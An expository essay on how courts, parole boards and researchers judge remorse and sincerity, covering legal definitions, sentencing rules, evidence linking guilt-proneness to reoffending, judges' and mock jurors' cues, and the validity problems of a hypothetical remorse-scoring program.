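# Can machines judge sincerity, remorse and contrition from language and behaviour?

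## What remorse and sincerity are, and where they affect how people are treated

Remorse is distress at having wronged someone, together with acceptance of responsibility and usually a wish to make amends. In most common-law countries it is a mitigating factor, meaning that it counts in favour of a lighter sentence. Rossmanith, Tudor and Proeve, drawing on interviews with 20 magistrates and judges in New South Wales, note that judges have to take remorse into account, so they must first decide whether a particular person feels it. Anyone who hopes to give some or all of that task to software that analyses faces, voices or text has the same difficulty.

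At a sentencing hearing in New South Wales, a man testified that he was remorseful. Nobody challenged this in cross-examination, and the judge gave no sign of disbelieving him during the hearing but then rejected the evidence. The man appealed, arguing that this was unfair. In 2015 the state's Court of Criminal Appeal disagreed because the offender bears the burden of establishing remorse, according to LEAP Legal Software's note on the case. The statute lets remorse count only if the offender has provided evidence of accepting responsibility, and has acknowledged the injury or loss or made reparation for it. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Mitigating factors under s 21A(3)* explains that, under case law, the court should also make a finding on whether the expression of remorse is genuine. Documents and conduct can provide much of the evidence for the statutory conditions, but the judge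 had only the man's word and an impression of him to decide whether his remorse was genuine.

### Remorse and its neighbours

English sentencing statutes leave the word undefined, although nearly every formal guideline uses it, as the High Court judge Cheema-Grubb (2017), in *What’s done cannot be undone*, pointed out. Several later writers start from a 2010 book, *Remorse*, by Michael Proeve, a forensic psychologist, and Steven Tudor, a legal scholar. Zhong, in *Judging Remorse*, condenses their account to a distressing emotion that arises from accepting personal responsibility for harming another person. On further reflection the person may also wish that the act had never happened and want to make restitution. Spelled out, Proeve and Tudor's elements are:

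- recognising that one has caused harm
- accepting responsibility for it
- inner turmoil
- a desire to atone
- a desire for forgiveness
- perhaps some action towards repair

Only the turmoil is a feeling in the ordinary sense. The rest are beliefs about one's own part in events and wishes about what to do next. In *‘Drugs That Make You Feel Bad’?*, Pugh and Maslen (2015) list the beliefs as that one did the act, that it affected an identifiable person, that it seriously wronged that person, and that one is to blame. To show what happens when one belief is missing, they describe Maciej Zientarski, who crashed a car at over 140 kilometres an hour, killing his passenger, and woke from a coma with no memory of the crash. A court found him guilty of causing death by dangerous driving, but he said he found it impossible to feel remorse. Other people could tell him what he had done, but Pugh and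 Maslen think that believing oneself blameworthy often requires access to one's intentions at the time, which he did not have.

Morse (2014), in *Reflections on Remorse*, criticises the version of the Proeve and Tudor definition that Zhong used. He objects that it is vague about whether the harm has to be a moral wrong, that genuine remorse need not be distressing (it can be cleansing), and that wanting to make restitution follows from remorse but isn't part of it. The first objection seems the strongest, because a definition that covers blameless accidents is a poor fit for a criminal court, where the defendant has usually been at fault.

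Remorse is easiest to distinguish from similar emotions by considering a single event. If a driver reads a message at the wheel and hits a cyclist, she can feel regret, the wish that things had gone otherwise, just by wishing she had taken another road. Morse borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's term "agent-regret" for the distress of causing harm without doing wrong. A careful driver whose car strikes a child running into the road may feel dreadful for years and have nothing to be remorseful about. Sadness doesn't even require having caused the harm, since a passer-by who saw the cyclist being hit can be as sad as the driver.

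A person who fears punishment is concerned for themselves. Bennett (2016), in *The Role of Remorse in Criminal Justice*, imagines breaking his mother's favourite vase and feeling mainly dread of what will happen to him. Similarly, the driver might lie awake worrying about her licence and the chance of prison. Bennett also separates remorse from guilt and shame by what a person dwells on in each. If the driver feels guilt, she dwells on having broken a rule she believes in, and wants to be clean of it. If she feels shame, she dwells on being the sort of person who would do this, and cannot face the neighbours. If she feels remorse, she thinks of the cyclist, who cannot walk because of her.

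These distinctions are less clear in practice than in theory. Cheema-Grubb draws one of them differently, describing guilt as transient and concerned with consequences for the self, which is close to what Bennett would call fear. The Oxford English Dictionary entry that Zhong quotes defines remorse as a kind of "deep regret or guilt". *I'm Not That Person*, a 2025 interview study of forensic psychiatric patients, first treated shame, guilt and regret as three separate themes, then merged them because the patients' accounts overlapped too much. Anyone who sorts defendants into the remorseful and the merely ashamed is therefore relying on a distinction that specialists have not agreed on and that defendants may not notice in themselves.

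Contrition is remorse together with a resolve to change, though many courts use the two words interchangeably. Zhong, Baranoski and colleagues (2014), in *So You're Sorry?*, presented the Proeve and Tudor definition of remorse to 23 judges in Connecticut, who generally agreed with it. One of the judges' additions was that a remorseful person "wishes to modify his or her behavior", which is the resolve that distinguishes contrition from remorse. Medical regulators instead distinguish remorse from insight. In doctors' disciplinary cases, according to *Professional regulation and attitudinal issues* (2025), "remorse" generally refers to feelings about past conduct, while "insight" bears on the risk of repetition.

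### Apology and sincerity

Remorse and contrition are mental states, while an apology is a spoken or written statement that acknowledges a wrong, accepts responsibility for it and expresses regret. Sincerity is the match between what a person expresses and what that person feels, believes or intends, so the same sentence can be sincere from one speaker and insincere from another.

A person can truthfully admit a wrong without feeling remorse. Suppose a fraudster tells his victim, "I took your savings, I had no right to, and you have had to sell your home." All of this may be true even if he feels nothing and is planning his next fraud. English law partly recognises this difference between admitting guilt and being sorry. Courts reduce sentences for guilty pleas on a sliding scale but have no such scale for remorse. Cheema-Grubb explains that the reasons for the guilty plea reduction are practical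 and apply whether or not the defendant is sorry.

The opposite failure, in which sincere remorse comes out badly or not at all, is harder for a court to notice. The Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines for England and Wales, consulted on how courts should assess remorse. Its *Miscellaneous amendments, response to consultation* includes a reply from the charity Revolving Doors about a woman whom the court had taken to be unremorseful. "I was in a state of shock," she said. "I didn't really feel anything." Her case is difficult for any theory of remorse. If remorse requires present distress, she arguably had none that day, yet she insists that her numbness did not mean she was not remorseful. In wording adopted in 2024, the Council warns courts that nervousness, mental disorder, learning disabilities, limited English, immaturity or an expectation of discrimination may affect a defendant's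 demeanour (visible and audible manner, such as posture, gaze and tone of voice) or how the defendant puts remorse into words.

Timing also makes remorse hard to judge, because it can change over time and a sentencing hearing captures it only once. Cheema-Grubb observes that deep remorse sometimes appears only long after sentencing, once the offender has had time to reflect. Remorse can also come and go. She relays psychiatrists' accounts of people who killed while psychotic, who may justify the killing while their delusions are strong and weep with horror at it when they are less ill.

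A defendant can feel remorse and self-pity at the same time. Canton (2018), in *How remorse alone can sometimes change the past*, quotes an English judge telling a defendant that he had seen "little remorse other than for your own situation". Two staff members at Revolving Doors, both of whom had worked in courts, wrote on Russell Webster's criminal-justice site that they had seen some people sob in the dock and others stand with their hands in their pockets. They thought neither behaviour showed what the person felt about the offence, since people cry from shame or self-pity and disengage from disregard or mental distress. Their account rests on experience, not measurement, but it suggests that asking whether a defendant is sincere is often too coarse a question. He may be partly sorry for the victim and rather more sorry for himself, so a judge who has to answer yes or no will misdescribe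 him.

### Where the judgment counts

Remorse matters most often in sentencing. Canton cites the Sentencing Council's *Crown Court Sentencing Survey*, which covered the court that tries the more serious cases in England and Wales. Remorse was the most common mitigating factor, and judges gave it as a reason for a lighter sentence in over a fifth of cases. Pugh and Maslen report that in the 2011 round it came first in six of eight offence types. The survey recorded what judges said they had taken into account, which may differ from what influenced them. The figures are also old, as the survey began in October 2010 and its last results, in the Sentencing Council's *Crown Court Sentencing Survey final annual publication released* (2015), cover 2014.

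English judges mostly assess remorse from second-hand evidence. Cheema-Grubb says that offenders almost never testify about their remorse at a sentencing hearing. Their advocate speaks instead, and the judge may have letters of apology or a probation officer's report. In the American federal courts, the sentencing guidelines allow a reduction for "acceptance of responsibility". Bennett finds it odd that the guidelines list signs anybody could verify, such as paying restitution early or surrendering promptly, yet under them appeal courts are meant to defer to the sentencing judge as uniquely placed to evaluate the defendant. Bennett infers, persuasively, that the judge is also expected to consider how the defendant behaved in court.

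Courts vary more in how they treat defendants who show no remorse. Canton wrote in 2018 that a lack of remorse would almost always lead to a heavier punishment, and quoted a judge who had called it "an aggravating feature". Under the Sentencing Council's *M3 Remorse* (2019), in force since October 2019, courts must never treat lack of remorse as aggravating. Canadian courts follow a similar general rule, to protect accused people's right to defend themselves, though Ruggeberg notes in *Remorselessness* that many of them accept an exception in unusual circumstances and have not clearly defined its limits. In New South Wales, remorse is a statutory mitigating factor, which an offender need prove only on the balance of probabilities, whereas aggravating factors must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Even where judges cannot add time for a lack of remorse, if two people commit the same offence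 and only one convinces the judge that they are remorseful, the other can still serve longer.

In American death penalty cases, jurors often decide the sentence. The Capital Jury Project interviewed people who had served on these juries in several states and asked them about 17 aggravating and mitigating factors. Zhong reports that in the South Carolina part of the study, failure to express remorse ranked third among the aggravating factors, behind a history of violent crime and future dangerousness. Almost 40% of jurors said it made them slightly or much more likely to vote for death. Jurors were recalling their decisions and may have made their reasons sound clearer than they were, but even a modest effect is serious when the sentence could be death.

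Parole boards officially assess risk, but Bennett argues that in practice their assessment often depends on whether the prisoner displays remorse. An innocent prisoner who honestly denies guilt can therefore be held longer. Harry Fletcher, who led the union of British probation officers, called a continued claim of innocence "always a barrier" to release.

In a rarer English procedure, a court can shorten the minimum term of someone who committed murder while under 18. This requires exceptional progress, and "genuine remorse" is one of the official signs of it. In 2016 a judge cut Graeme Slavin's minimum term from 17 years to 15, on evidence that Cheema-Grubb calls exceptionally compelling. It went back to 2007, so it covered far more of his conduct than a judge could observe in a morning in court.

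Officials also consider remorse when deciding on clemency, as do American courts when deciding whether to try a juvenile as an adult. Remorse can also bear on guilt itself. Bennett suggests that a defendant who admits killing but denies intending to may sound more convincing if visibly troubled in the witness box. People reward remorse even when the stakes are low. In a survey of over 1,000 American and Canadian drivers that Zhong describes, expressing remorse to the police officer was the most effective way to reduce the cost of a speeding ticket, lowering it by about $34. Why remorse should earn better treatment is disputed.

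### Terms for measuring a judgment

Researchers can use the same terms to evaluate a judge's verdicts on remorse and a program's. *Ground truth* is the independently known right answer. For a roadside breath test, it is the driver's blood alcohol level, which a laboratory can measure. No laboratory test measures remorse, so researchers often check verdicts against a *criterion*, an observable outcome such as reoffending. That outcome may not match the offender's actual remorse. Pugh and Maslen describe an offender who sincerely resolves never to repeat the crime but later gives way to a compulsion. The reoffending criterion would class that remorse as false, and it would class a man who felt nothing as remorseful if fear of prison kept him out of trouble.

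*Reliability* is the degree to which different judges, or one judge at different times, reach the same answer. The Connecticut judges' reliability was poor because some took eye contact as a sign of remorse and others took its absence as one. When two judges reach opposite conclusions about the same defendant, at least one is wrong, so poor reliability limits accuracy. Good reliability does not ensure accuracy, because judges who all took tears for remorse would agree with one another but be fooled by any defendant who could fake them.

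*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures what it is named after. A program that gives each written apology a "remorse score" might give higher scores to longer letters with more polished sentences. Even if it gave the same letter the same score every time, it could be measuring the defendant's education or the quality of their lawyer. In 2014, Morse listed creating a reliable and valid instrument for identifying remorse among the jobs that forensic psychiatrists might take on.

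*Accuracy*, the share of answers that are right, means little without the chance level, which is the average score from guessing. If half the apologies in an experiment are sincere and half are not, tossing a coin gets 50% right on average, so the chance level is 50%. With four equally common answers, it is 25%. The number of attempts also matters. Tossing a coin gets at least six out of ten right about 38% of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time.

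Sincere and insincere defendants need not be equally common in real courtrooms. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the trait in question, such as the share of apologising defendants who are insincere. If that share is 10%, a judge who believes every apology will be right 90% of the time but will catch no insincere defendants. The base rate also affects how often a finding of insincerity is correct. If 100 of 1,000 defendants are insincere, a test that correctly classifies 70% of each group will flag 70 insincere defendants and 270 sincere ones, so nearly four in five of those flagged are sincere. Without ground truth, nobody can know the real base rate in a courtroom.

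## What a judgment of remorse could be checked against

The right criterion for a judgment of remorse depends on why remorse is supposed to matter. Later convictions are a fair test if courts shorten sentences because remorseful people reoffend less, but a poor one if courts do it because remorseful people deserve less punishment, since someone can be deeply sorry and still reoffend.

Judges disagree about why remorse matters. Zhong and colleagues interviewed judges in Connecticut, some of whom connected remorse with all four standard purposes of punishment: deterring crime, keeping offenders off the streets, reforming them and giving them what they deserve. Others connected it only with what offenders deserve, and some thought it had no place in the process.

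### Why remorse might count

In *Feeling Sorry?*, the legal scholars Bagaric and Amarasekara (2001) considered the possible grounds for reducing a sentence for remorse, rejected them all and concluded that courts should ignore remorse. They accepted that some offenders would serve longer as a result. To offset this, they suggested that courts also ignore aggravating factors such as previous convictions, which they thought equally hard to justify.

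The most practical reason for giving remorseful offenders shorter sentences is that they are less likely to offend again, so the state needs less prison time to deter or reform them. Richard Posner, an American federal appeals judge, wrote that a person who feels genuine remorse is "on the way to developing those internal checks" that keep many people from crime. Ruggeberg writes in *The Remorse Dilemma* that Canadian courts similarly treat remorse as a possible sign of a changed attitude that makes further offending less likely.

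Bagaric and Amarasekara replied that there was no evidence that contrite offenders reoffend less. Bibas and Bierschbach (2004), in *Integrating Remorse and Apology into Criminal Procedure*, want remorse to play a larger part in criminal justice, but call this reasoning "dubious at best". They add that a discount could weaken deterrence for others, because people considering a crime would learn that seeming remorseful can lower the penalty.

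Tudor, in *The Relevance of Remorse in Sentencing*, a reply to Bagaric and Amarasekara, argues that general trends need not bind a judge. If she is justifiably confident that this offender's remorse will keep him from reoffending, she can act on that confidence whatever other offenders do. But it is hard to see what would justify it. If remorseful offenders as a group reoffended as often as everyone else, she would need some further reason to think this man an exception, such as his having stopped drinking, and her prediction would then rest on that reason instead of his remorse. Tudor also assumes throughout that the remorse is genuine. That is fair in an argument about whether remorse should count, but his defence can't help a judge who doesn't know whether the remorse is genuine.

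The argument from desert against a discount for remorse is simpler. Under the usual retributive theory, an offender deserves punishment in proportion to the harm he did and how culpable he was in doing it. Neither changes afterwards, so an assault in January is no less serious because the attacker is sorry in March. Tudor replies that blaming happens at a particular time. He grants that the attacker's responsibility for the assault stays the same, but thinks that how severely others should censure him in March can depend on what has happened since. Tudor claims only that retributivists can consistently take remorse into account, not that they should.

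Some retributivists look at the offender's character as well as the act. Bibas and Bierschbach point out that this can count against a remorseful offender. He evidently has a conscience, so he must have suppressed it to commit the crime, whereas a thoughtless thug had less to suppress. Mercy avoids this problem because a merciful court knowingly gives someone less than he deserves, but the court then has to explain why an equally guilty person should get more.

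Bagaric and Amarasekara also object that offenders ought to be sorry, and nobody earns a reward for doing what they ought to do anyway. Tudor replies that parents reward a child for passing exams they expected her to pass. That seems right about praise, but it is less obvious that the same reasoning justifies taking a year off a prison sentence.

The philosopher R. A. Duff sees punishment as a message of censure, meant to bring the offender to repent, but he does not favour shorter sentences for offenders who have already repented. In Tudor's summary, Duff thinks that the sentence must still reflect the seriousness of the offence, and that serving it gives the offender a way to express repentance. Tudor thinks the message can depend on who receives it. When we reproach someone and they apologise, we lower our voice and choose milder words, and a shorter sentence could be the court's equivalent.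 He does not think the sentence should fall to zero, because the court must still name the wrong. But in ordinary life we soften because we believe the apology, and a court would need grounds for believing the offender's.

Bibas and Bierschbach's own case rests on what remorse does for other people. A mugging leaves the victim feeling belittled as well as poorer, and an apology can take back the insult. They describe a hit-and-run driver who left a man in a coma and whose lawyer discouraged her from apologising. Eight months later she said she was sorry for what had happened, without acknowledging her part in it, and the family was left frustrated. Restorative-justice conferences, where offenders and victims meet to discuss the crime and how to repair the harm, seem to do better. Bibas and Bierschbach cite four studies covering 550 offenders, in which 74% of those who attended a conference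 apologised. Of those whose only opportunity came in court, 71% did not. (They say that conference participants were 6.9 times more likely to apologise, but that figure matches a ratio of odds. The percentages, 74 against 29, differ by a factor of about two and a half.)

These benefits are a good reason to let offenders and victims meet, but a weaker reason to shorten anyone's sentence. Bibas and Bierschbach themselves want apology to supplement punishment, not replace it. Bagaric and Amarasekara think courts should not consider forgiveness at all, because it is a private matter between the people concerned. Tudor thinks this is too strict, because a court that speaks for the community can give some weight to the victim's anger or forgiveness.

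### What would count as a right answer

If the aim is to prevent crime, the test of a judgment of remorse is what the offender does later. Researchers can observe this, although arrest records miss crimes the police never hear about and include some arrests of innocent people.

If the aim is to help the victim, the criterion is the victim's perception. Researchers can ask whether she believed the apology and whether it did her any good. By this standard a faked apology that comforts her is a success, and Bibas and Bierschbach accept this, writing that even insincere apologies are better than nothing. In *Invasions of Conscience and Faked Apologies*, Bibas later conceded to the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy that remorse and apology often fail, but still thought them worth pursuing. Asking the victim only on the day would not be enough, because one who is comforted in court but hears a month later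 that the offender joked about it on the way out may end up worse off than if he had said nothing.

Judgments about desert and mercy depend on whether the offender actually feels remorse. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have to collect signs of it, such as what he says in private or whether he repays money before anyone orders him to. Each sign could have another cause, such as a lawyer telling him to repay the money. More signs can make a conclusion more plausible, but without an independent way to establish whether he was remorseful, nobody can work out how often such conclusions are wrong. Researchers who study lying also have problems with the quality of their labels, but they can at least sometimes establish whether a statement was true.

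If remorse is a moral reply, a judgment of it could be checked against either the offender's inner state or an audience's perception. For Tudor the reply has to be meant, so the check would be against the inner state. The sociologist Richard Weisman examined 178 Canadian cases and described remorse in court as a "moral performance" with a script in which the offender accepts responsibility, visibly suffers and shows signs of transformation. Bronnimann (2020), in *Remorse in Parole Hearings*, observes that sincerity matters less on this view, since an offender who performs remorse has publicly submitted to the community's norms whatever he feels. She also notes that a more fixed ritual is easier to feign.

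One alternative is to judge the apology instead of the feeling. In *Apologies in Criminal Sentencing*, Smith (2017) proposes that experienced administrators code apologies against accepted public criteria, which he thinks is fairer than relying on a judge's impression of what the defendant feels. Two coders can check whether they agree that a letter admits the act and names the person harmed, and the defendant can dispute their answer. This would make assessments more reliable and open, but it would not show whether the defendant was sorry, because a well-advised defendant could meet every criterion without feeling any remorse.

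### Whether remorse predicts reoffending

Later conduct is the easiest criterion to collect, and several researchers have compared it with some form of remorse. Among the older studies Bronnimann reviews, a 1988 study of people who had been on probation found no statistically significant link between expressing remorse and reoffending, and only a slight one with cooperating during probation. A 2000 Canadian study of remorse in psychiatric assessments of violent offenders found no significant link either. But two studies of youth justice conferences in the early 2000s found that young people who expressed remorse at their conference were less likely to reoffend. Such an expression of remorse is quite close to what a judge sees, although the young person speaks to the victim, often at some length, and not through a lawyer.

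Stronger evidence comes from psychological research that distinguishes guilt about something one did from shame about the kind of person one is. Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, assessed 476 jail inmates soon after they arrived, measuring how prone they were to guilt, shame and blaming others. A year after the inmates' release, the researchers interviewed 332 of them and obtained official arrest records for 446. The interviews covered undetected crimes as well as arrests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*.

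Inmates who were more prone to guilt reoffended less in that first year. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame other people, and inmates who blamed others reoffended more. Once the researchers accounted for blame, inmates who were more prone to shame reoffended less. A defendant's manner may therefore be an incomplete guide to remorse, since two defendants who look equally miserable may differ in whether they blame someone else.

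Studies of younger offenders suggest the same. Daniela Hosser and colleagues repeatedly interviewed 1,243 young prisoners in Germany about how often they felt guilt and shame. Bronnimann reports that frequent guilt predicted less reoffending and frequent shame predicted more. About 48% of the prisoners said soon after arriving that they often felt guilt, but such feelings fell rapidly over the first weeks. In a 2017 study, Ryan Meldrum and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort adolescent offenders by how prone they were to remorse, and those more prone to it had fewer rearrests.

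Spice (2013), in *Remorse, Psychopathology, Psychopathic Characteristics, and Recidivism among Adolescent Offenders*, compared such questionnaires with the remorse ratings that clinicians already use. He followed adolescents on probation in British Columbia for up to six months. Guilt on the questionnaire predicted reoffending even after he controlled for established risk factors and, separately, for the existing ratings. The study had only 97 participants, so the result needs repeating. He also notes that one widely used checklist lets an assessor infer a lack of remorse from bragging, or from a young person repeatedly doing things that harm others. People who have offended repeatedly are more likely to offend again, so an item scored this way could predict reoffending even if the assessor had learned nothing about what the young person felt.

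Bagaric and Amarasekara's claim that there is no evidence is therefore out of date, but the newer evidence helps a sentencing judge less than it seems to. Guilt-proneness is a disposition, and researchers usually measure it by describing everyday mishaps and asking people how they would probably react. A judge wants to know how one person feels about one crime, and has to find out from someone who could get a shorter sentence by seeming remorseful. Someone who readily feels guilty about a broken promise may feel nothing about defrauding a bank, and a generally callous person may be tormented by one death.

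What the questionnaires measure is also in doubt. *What do the TOSCA guilt and shame scales really measure* (Giner-Sorolla, Piazza and Espinosa, 2011) suggests that the guilt scale of the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, a standard questionnaire for guilt and shame, may capture people's motivation to make amends and not the experience of guilt. If so, the wish to put things right may be the part of remorse that predicts good behaviour, and the distress that courts look for may matter less. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* questions the sharp division between constructive guilt and destructive shame, citing Tangney and Stuewig's own view that, among offenders, some shame is better than no self-critical emotion at all.

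Even if we knew exactly which prisoners were remorseful, much reoffending would remain unexplained. A former parole commissioner in Rhode Island told Bronnimann that he often saw prisoners express sincere remorse, go free and return a year later for a similar crime. Most had an addiction, he said. They had been sober in prison, but after their release they lost a relationship or failed to find work, relapsed and stole. Ellen Kirschbaum, who ran Arizona's clemency board, said of prisoners who swear to stay clean, "They always say that and they mean it too."

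Later conduct can be weak evidence of remorse, even if remorseful prisoners reoffend less often. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 1,000 released prisoners are remorseful, and that 40% of the remorseful reoffend compared with 50% of the rest. A parole board would find that difference useful. But if a researcher labelled everyone who stayed out of trouble as remorseful and everyone who reoffended as remorseless, she would correctly label 300 of the remorseful prisoners and 250 of the others. She would be right about 55% of the prisoners, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

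### A remorse score trained on reconvictions

Suppose a company collects thousands of apology letters from court files, finds out which writers were reconvicted within three years, and trains a program to predict reconviction from the text. The company calls the output a remorse score. The program does better than chance, so the company has some evidence for its product.

The program will use whatever in the letters helps it predict reconviction. A man who writes that he has a job waiting and a daughter starting school is probably less likely to be reconvicted, so he gets a high score whether or not he has thought about his victim. A woman who writes honestly that she stole to buy heroin and cannot stop thinking about the old man she robbed may get a low score because of the heroin. Neither score is a mistake by the company's criterion. If she relapses, as the commissioner's experience suggests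 she might, her reconviction will count as confirmation that the program was right.

This is a risk assessment tool, whatever the company calls it. There may be a case for using one, but it has to be justified like any other risk tool, including by showing whether it adds anything to age and criminal record. A court that already has a risk assessment could count the same facts twice, once as risk and again as a lack of remorse. The name also changes what the court tells the defendant. Her lawyer can test the statistical claim that people who write letters like hers are often reconvicted, but nothing in the training data supports accusing her of not being sorry.

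Switching to other training data would bring new problems. A program trained on victims' ratings would learn what victims find convincing, which could help someone arrange a restorative meeting but could equally help someone write a fake apology. A program trained on judges' past verdicts would learn to imitate judges, whose accuracy is in question.

### The best study anyone could run

A better study would collect several criteria for the same people and keep them separate. Researchers might recruit a few thousand defendants who had pleaded guilty to crimes with an identifiable victim, and record what each said at the sentencing hearing. Human judges and a program would then assess each defendant's remorse from the recording, and the researchers would make those assessments final before learning anything else about the defendants.

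Next, the researchers would interview the offenders in confidence, after sentencing, with a legal guarantee that no answer could reach a court, prison or parole board. The interviews should start within days, because guilt faded quickly among the German prisoners, and continue at intervals. Interviewers should ask about the actual crime. In *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders*, offenders rated six items about their own offence, such as "I feel guilty" and "I feel regret", before and after the mediation. Their answers were highly consistent with one another (0.91 before and 0.85 after, where 1 is the maximum). A plan for Tangney's jail research, listed on the grants database Grantome, already included much of this design, with interviews about the offence itself just before release and follow-up after one and three years.

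The follow-up should last several years and combine official records with confidential questions about undetected crimes. Researchers would also record repayments and other amends that no one had ordered, and ask willing victims what they thought of the apology, both at the time and later. They could then see which of these measures the courtroom judgments of remorse matched. If a program's judgments predicted reconviction but were unrelated to what people said in confidence, it would be a risk tool. If they matched the confidential reports but did not predict reconviction, the program might be detecting remorse. That would interest anyone who thinks remorse affects how much punishment a person deserves, but it would be of little use to a parole board.

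Sentencing would complicate the results, because a defendant whom the judge believes may get a shorter sentence or avoid prison, and that could affect whether he reoffends. The researchers could compare people who received similar sentences, but those people would differ in other ways. Parole judgments are even harder to check, because boards tend to release the prisoners who convince them, and nobody can find out whether the others would have reoffended if released.

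The confidential reports would be the most serious weakness. Even with no reward for faking, people want to think well of themselves, and a man may tell an interviewer that he is sorry because he would like it to be true. Others lack the words for their remorse, or do not feel any yet. The numb woman in the Sentencing Council's consultation might have reported no distress on the day of her hearing and a great deal a year later, and the researchers would have to decide which answer to use as the label for what the court saw. People who agree to years of interviews about their crimes may also be unusually remorseful, or unusually keen to seem so. If the program's judgments closely matched the reports, that would therefore show that it could predict what volunteers say about themselves in private, which may not be what they feel.

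The study would also show this only for defendants who did not know how the program scored them. Once a court began to use the program, defence lawyers would work out which phrases raised the score and advise their clients to use them, so the researchers would have to repeat the study on people who had taken that advice.

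## How well judges and juries recognise remorse

Nobody has run a study like that on judges, with or without a program for comparison. Researchers have interviewed judges about how they recognise remorse, tested mock jurors on invented defendants, and asked people who served on death penalty juries what they thought of the defendant. Although this research shows a good deal about what persuades people that someone is remorseful, it provides very little evidence of how often they are right.

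### What judges look for

For the Connecticut study, Zhong and colleagues approached 32 of the state's 124 criminal judges. The 23 who agreed had each been a judge for at least seven years, and most talked for about an hour. They described six kinds of evidence of remorse: what defendants say, their body language, their general attitude, their conduct outside court, what people who know them say, and an overall impression, which one judge called a "gut instinct".

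Eye contact was one of several signs that the judges read in opposite ways. Some thought a lowered head was respectful, and others thought it showed a lack of remorse. Silence could mean that a defendant was shy, frightened or ill, or that he did not care. Some judges looked for tears, but one thought that being "calm, cold, cool, and collected" was consistent with remorse. They also disagreed about letters of apology. One judge ordered young offenders to write them so that the victim would know the offender had expressed sorrow and might take some comfort from it. Another saw no sense in ordering them, because anyone who wanted to apologise would do so anyway, and a third disliked them because victims can find them intimidating.

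The judges disagreed about whether an Alford plea shows a lack of remorse. In an Alford plea, a defendant pleads guilty without admitting the crime, conceding only that the prosecution would probably win. Some judges saw this as a tactical choice that reveals nothing about remorse, while others called it the opposite of remorse. Zhong and colleagues were surprised that the second group did not mention that the defendant might be following a lawyer's advice. Judges also disagreed about defendants who are defiant until conviction and then become contrite. Some suspected an act, but others had seen people change while awaiting sentence, once they had the right medication or had come off drugs.

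The judges' confidence varied as widely as their methods. One, citing 40 years of dealing with people, claimed to be "pretty good at picking out the fakers". Another said judges see only "bits and slices" of a person in a very formal setting, and that it was "the height of arrogance" for them to think they could tell whether someone's remorse was real.

The judges interviewed did not assess the same defendants, so the interviews don't measure how often two judges would disagree about the same person. Two judges with opposite views on eye contact might still reach the same verdict if both gave more weight to the defendant's record. Zhong and colleagues suggest measuring agreement with a larger survey. Those interviewed may also have thought more about mental states than most judges have, because the researchers recruited the first judges from those who had worked with Yale's psychiatry department,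 then asked them to suggest others.

Many of the 20 judges and magistrates whom Rossmanith and colleagues interviewed in New South Wales also wanted to see remorse in the courtroom, and they were often confident that they could recognise it. Greberman and Berryessa (2025) interviewed the largest group, 61 state judges from around the United States, for *The Double-Edged Sword of Remorse and Emotions*, and asked them to recall genuine and insincere displays of remorse. Again, some judges relied on gut feeling, but many were very sceptical of any emotional display and worried about "crocodile tears".

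Scepticism is no safer than trust, because a judge who distrusts all tears will catch more people who are faking but will also disbelieve more people whose tears are real. One Oregon judge in the study seemed aware of this. The judge thought there was a way of expressing remorse that nearly everyone could relate to, but worried that "we might miss" defendants who want to express it and do not know how.

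Judges seldom find out when they have been wrong about remorse, which makes their experience a weaker reason for confidence. SBS's *How much does remorse play a part in Australia's court rooms?* includes an interview with Sonia Scott, whom a New South Wales judge sentenced to three years for robbery in 2015. The judge found that she had shown some remorse. Scott told the broadcaster that she cried and looked sad because her lawyer had advised her to put on a show. She did feel remorse about what her arrest had done to her children, but none towards her victims. Her distress may have been partly real, in which case the judge's mistake was about whom it was for.

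Arthur Bolkas told SBS a similar story about his sentencing for a series of armed robberies in Melbourne in the 1970s. His barrister had told him to cut his hair, wear a conservative suit and cry if he could. The judge credited him with some "penitence and resolve to reform". Bolkas says he felt true remorse only more than 15 years after leaving prison, when a school cancelled his talk because a teacher had threatened to resign if he came. He had held up her aunt, who was still traumatised. Two offenders' accounts on a television programme cannot show how often judges are fooled, and people may exaggerate their success. But without those accounts, anyone relying on the court records would have counted both offenders as remorseful.

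### What moves mock jurors

Judges may not know everything that influences their decisions, and interviews cannot reveal influences they don't know about. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same case, vary only the defendant's emotion and compare the decisions. *The ‘emotional defendant effect’* (Van Doorn and Kunst, 2025) reviews 32 such experiments. University students took part in 23. Two used professionals, such as lawyers or people who work with sex offenders and their victims, but none used judges.

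Eleven of the experiments tested whether remorse affects the sentence. Five found a significant effect, generally a lighter sentence for a remorseful defendant, and six found no significant effect. None of the five experiments involving rape or sexual assault found that the defendant's emotion changed the sentence.

Remorse could also count against a defendant before conviction. In three of the five experiments on remorse and guilt, mock jurors were more likely to find a remorseful defendant guilty, at least in some conditions. In one of the three, this happened when the defendant gave no explanation for what he had done, but when he denied the crime, jurors were less likely to find him guilty if he showed remorse. Jurors may take remorse as an admission when nothing else explains it.

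Three experiments separated what defendants say from how they say it. In 2012, Corwin and colleagues showed 184 American students a video of a murder defendant and asked them to choose between life in prison without parole and death. The researchers varied whether he showed remorse and whether he did so in his words or his manner. According to van Doorn and Kunst, defendants whose words and manner were both remorseful received harsher sentences than those whose words and manner did not match. This is surprising because one would expect a mismatch to look insincere. Lo and colleagues (2016) found instead that a neutral tone led to a harsher sentence than a remorseful one, whatever the defendant said. Silver and Berryessa (2023) compared showing no remorse with expressing it through words, manner or making amends, and found that words and manner had the largest effects. The experiments differ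 too much in design to be reconciled, and van Doorn and Kunst advise caution about all three.

Other experiments suggest that observers' expectations affect how they interpret a defendant's manner. Douglass and colleagues (2016) showed 60 students a murder suspect who was either emotional or flat. The students rated the flat suspect as more likely to be guilty, but only if the researchers had told them to expect emotion. DeCelles and colleagues (2021) found in several experiments that people thought an angry defendant was more likely to be guilty than a calm one. So did 136 legal professionals, who were also more suspicious of a silent defendant than of a calm one. Some researchers argue that anger is more common among falsely accused people than among guilty people who are lying. If they are right, observers are treating a possible sign of innocence as a sign of guilt.

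Van Doorn and Kunst think that emotion affects these decisions mainly by changing what people think of the defendant's character. A defendant who seems upset also seems more decent, and people give lighter punishments to defendants who seem decent. This fits the Connecticut interviews, in which judges often did not separate remorse from character in general.

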